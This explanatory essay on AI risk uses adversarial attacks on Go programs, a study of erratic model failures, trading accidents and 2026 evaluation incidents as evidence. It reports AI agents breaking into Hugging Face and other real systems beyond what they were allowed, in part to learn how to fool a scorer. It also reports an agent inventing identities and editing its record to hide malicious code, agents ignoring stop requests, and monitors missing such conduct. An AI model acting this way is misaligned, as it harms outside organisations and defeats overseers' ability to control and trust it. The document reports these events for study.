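Repairs have only partly worked. In a 2024 paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on examples of the attack, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the type of neural network. The repairs gave some protection against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every repaired program in most games, usually with another version of the ring. Go should be one of the easier places to fix a flaw like this, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and researchers could play as many games as they liked.

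These games offer sceptics about superintelligence some encouragement, because a system may be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. But finding the weakness took a computer and a great deal of practice against a program that didn't change in response. People might not get to practise like that against a system trying to take power. The flaw would also be dangerous if the program were guarding something, since an attacker could practise on a copy.

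### Consistent and erratic failures

KataGo's mistake was consistent, so the same trick kept working. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems usually fail in this way or more erratically. They divide a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A system that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first system's errors are predictable. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

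Hägele and colleagues tested four kinds of model, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more erratic but about as accurate.

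The effect of model size was less clear. In one family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but about as erratic or more so on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so they seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

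Hägele and colleagues conclude that harm from advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, a misaligned system would probably fail to carry out a plan that takes years, because it would keep losing track of what it was doing.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on these results. Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall. If squared bias drops from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3, the system has become more reliable, but its error-incoherence has risen from 50 to 75 per cent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones can work for much longer without help. The tasks also had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe training had given the models roughly the right goal. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias would come to account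 for most of the error as models improve. The experiments didn't test that case, which is the one people who fear misaligned AI have in mind.

Erratic failures are easier to contain if someone can compare several attempts before acting. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. Averaging does not reduce bias, and it cannot help after a system has deleted files or sent money. Erratic failures are also hard to find in advance. If a system does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Software is quick to copy, so the system could easily run a million times a day, and the failure would then happen about 100 times a day.

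A consistent failure is easier to reproduce and study, as the Go researchers found, but every copy of the system will probably share it. If the failure is a wrong aim, the copies' mistakes will add up instead of cancelling out. A capable system with a wrong aim might also behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it, in which case repeating the test would not reveal the problem.

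## Incidents caused by systems that are not superintelligent

Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to set up, so real-world accidents provide separate evidence. Two of the best-documented accidents involved automated trading programs that could only buy and sell.

### Two accidents in automated trading

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and share trading, traces the crash to one large sale. Investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous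 minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

This rule created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the program sold 900. High-speed programs at other firms bought many of these and sold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume without bringing in lasting buyers. If the volume doubled, the program doubled its sales, even though the price was falling. The program finished within 20 minutes. When people had entered some of the orders for an earlier sale, the same company took more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

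An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The sale may not fully explain the crash. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same market with large orders that he meant to cancel, and American authorities said he had contributed to the crash.

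On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing new software set off an old defect at Knight Capital, a firm that handled share orders for other brokers. The program that sent out orders stopped registering when they had been filled. It sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to Courthouse News. This took 45 minutes. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million, according to the SEC. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

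Knight's staff had a chance to prevent it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 automated emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the servers where it was working properly, which made things worse.

Neither program had much skill. A single program did the damage at Knight, while the Flash Crash required many programs reacting to each other. In both cases, people made the original mistakes and gave the programs access to the market without a limit that would have stopped them early. The programs' speed made these mistakes disastrous, since a clerk at Knight could have entered a few wrong orders but not 4 million before 10:30 a.m.

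These cases are good evidence that a system with almost no intelligence can do a lot of harm. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because financial losses, unlike deaths, can be repaid.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of these tasks. Some were impossible, though their designers hadn't intended that.

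OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it, and a message board grew from there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

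According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the same name, many of the agents found a way within four hours to produce the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal the answers. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have handed in their flags days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

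The agents found and combined several previously unknown security flaws, which takes expertise, but they also spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. The main model was an internal one similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done some of what the group of agents did, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. One agent acted as a manager and gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active.

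This is some evidence against Naam's view that swarms of agents achieve less than people expect, though the swarm was not well run. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

These agents often cooperated without much of a reason, although sceptics about AI cooperation doubt that separate systems would have a reason to trust each other. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. One agent stopped because it was about to do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

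On 11 July the agents went from first finding a way into Hugging Face's data to running their own code on its servers in less than a day. By the next day they had administrator-level control in several parts of its network.

The agents were supposed to have no internet connection, so they had to obtain most of their access themselves. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it applies to its public products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

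Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the managers who dealt with it didn't know about the board or what it meant. They repaired the system, and the tests resumed.

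OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the software using lessons from this incident.

The attack had already slowed before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. A large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. The other runs had found little of use. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents turned back to OpenAI's research systems and eventually gained full control of one cluster of computers. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the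 OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

The agents took a limited amount of private data and many passwords and keys. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

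Using one AI to check another was also a problem in the investigation itself. Most of the about 1,300 records of agents' work were far too long to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although this model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it lied to them. At least 96 of the records also contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The false entries that the investigators found were small and obvious, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

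### The British tests and Anthropic's disclosure

Later the same month, agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs altogether. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

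In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

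On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for three days, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs.

Access mattered most here. AISI had deliberately given the agents an open internet connection, and had switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do. The agent was skilled enough to attempt a fairly elaborate deception but not to fool a careful reviewer. The number of agents played a small part, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Human error also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. That can't be the full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve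 the task properly.

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The comparison fits because the agent tried to do what AISI had asked, but in a way AISI would never have wanted.

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other.

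This took much less skill than the Hugging Face attack, since the models mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. They also worked alone. Speed mattered in one case. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the package registry automatically removed it. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. A third, which Anthropic had not released, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

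Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It withdrew part of this account in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

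The revised account is more worrying, because better instructions might not have been enough. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It relies on the model's written reasoning, which led the monitor to treat the attack as a simulation.

### How much comfort to take from the outcomes

These incidents are strong evidence that limited intelligence is not enough to make AI safe. None of the systems was superintelligent, and each did something that its operators hadn't intended and would have forbidden. Differences in access explain much of what happened, as Luuk would expect. Limited intelligence may stop a system from carrying out a brilliant plan, but it also leaves the system prone to basic mistakes, which sometimes made these incidents worse. An agent that understood the scorer would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, and one that judged its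 surroundings better might not have mistaken a real company for part of an exercise.

However, people have dealt with every one of these incidents, and nobody is known to have died or suffered lasting harm beyond lost money and exposed data. Ordinary precautions did much to limit the harm. A maintainer read the code before approving it, and Hugging Face cut off the intruders. Investigators could then read the records, and developers changed how they ran their tests.

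Developers also stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of a problem. AISI cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept delay and expense after a scare, but each company decided for itself what to stop.

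Human intervention only partly explains why the damage was limited. Nobody interrupted the agents in Anthropic's incidents, which the company discovered only when it searched its records. Most participants in the Hugging Face attack had dropped out before OpenAI noticed it. The harm also stayed low partly because the agents had narrow goals. They were trying to pass a test and had no further use for a stolen password once the test was over. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they had done.

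None of these incidents tested whether people could stop a system that wanted to keep running, and such a system could have done a lot in the eight days it took OpenAI to notice the attack. A critic could reasonably reply that the aims seen in these incidents are the ones AI systems actually have, so the record is a fair guide to the near future, and that may be right.

### Why the incidents give no probability of catastrophe

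The incidents do not give a single rate. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later checked records that this review had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found nothing as bad or worse. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million.

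The highest of these rates is nearly six million times the lowest. They differ mostly because AISI counted runs in which an agent had a hard hacking task and an open connection, while the great majority of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Nobody knows which rate best reflects the conditions in which companies will use future agents. The rate also depends on the model. When Anthropic simulated one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

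A rate of break-ins would not be a rate of catastrophes anyway, and there have been no catastrophes to count. Statisticians can still put an upper limit on the chance of something that has never happened. If it has probability p in each run, the chance of getting through n independent runs without it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If each run has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in n runs falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so a clean record over n runs suggests that p is probably below 3/n. For 481 million runs, the limit is about one in 160 million. If the world's agents carried out a billion runs a year, that limit would still allow about six catastrophes a year. The true figure could be far lower, or zero, but we can't tell from a clean record of this size.

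Even this limit assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs will resemble those in the record. The Hugging Face agents recruited each other, so 700 of them joining an attack is much closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. Developers also keep releasing more capable models and giving them more access, which could raise the chance of a catastrophe. Better training and monitoring could lower it.

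The known incidents are also only the ones that somebody found and reported. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and it wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst. With good logs, researchers could estimate how often agents break into other people's systems under particular conditions. The logs would provide much less evidence about the later steps that a catastrophe would require, such as gathering enough resources to survive a determined attempt at shutdown, because no agent in these incidents got that far.
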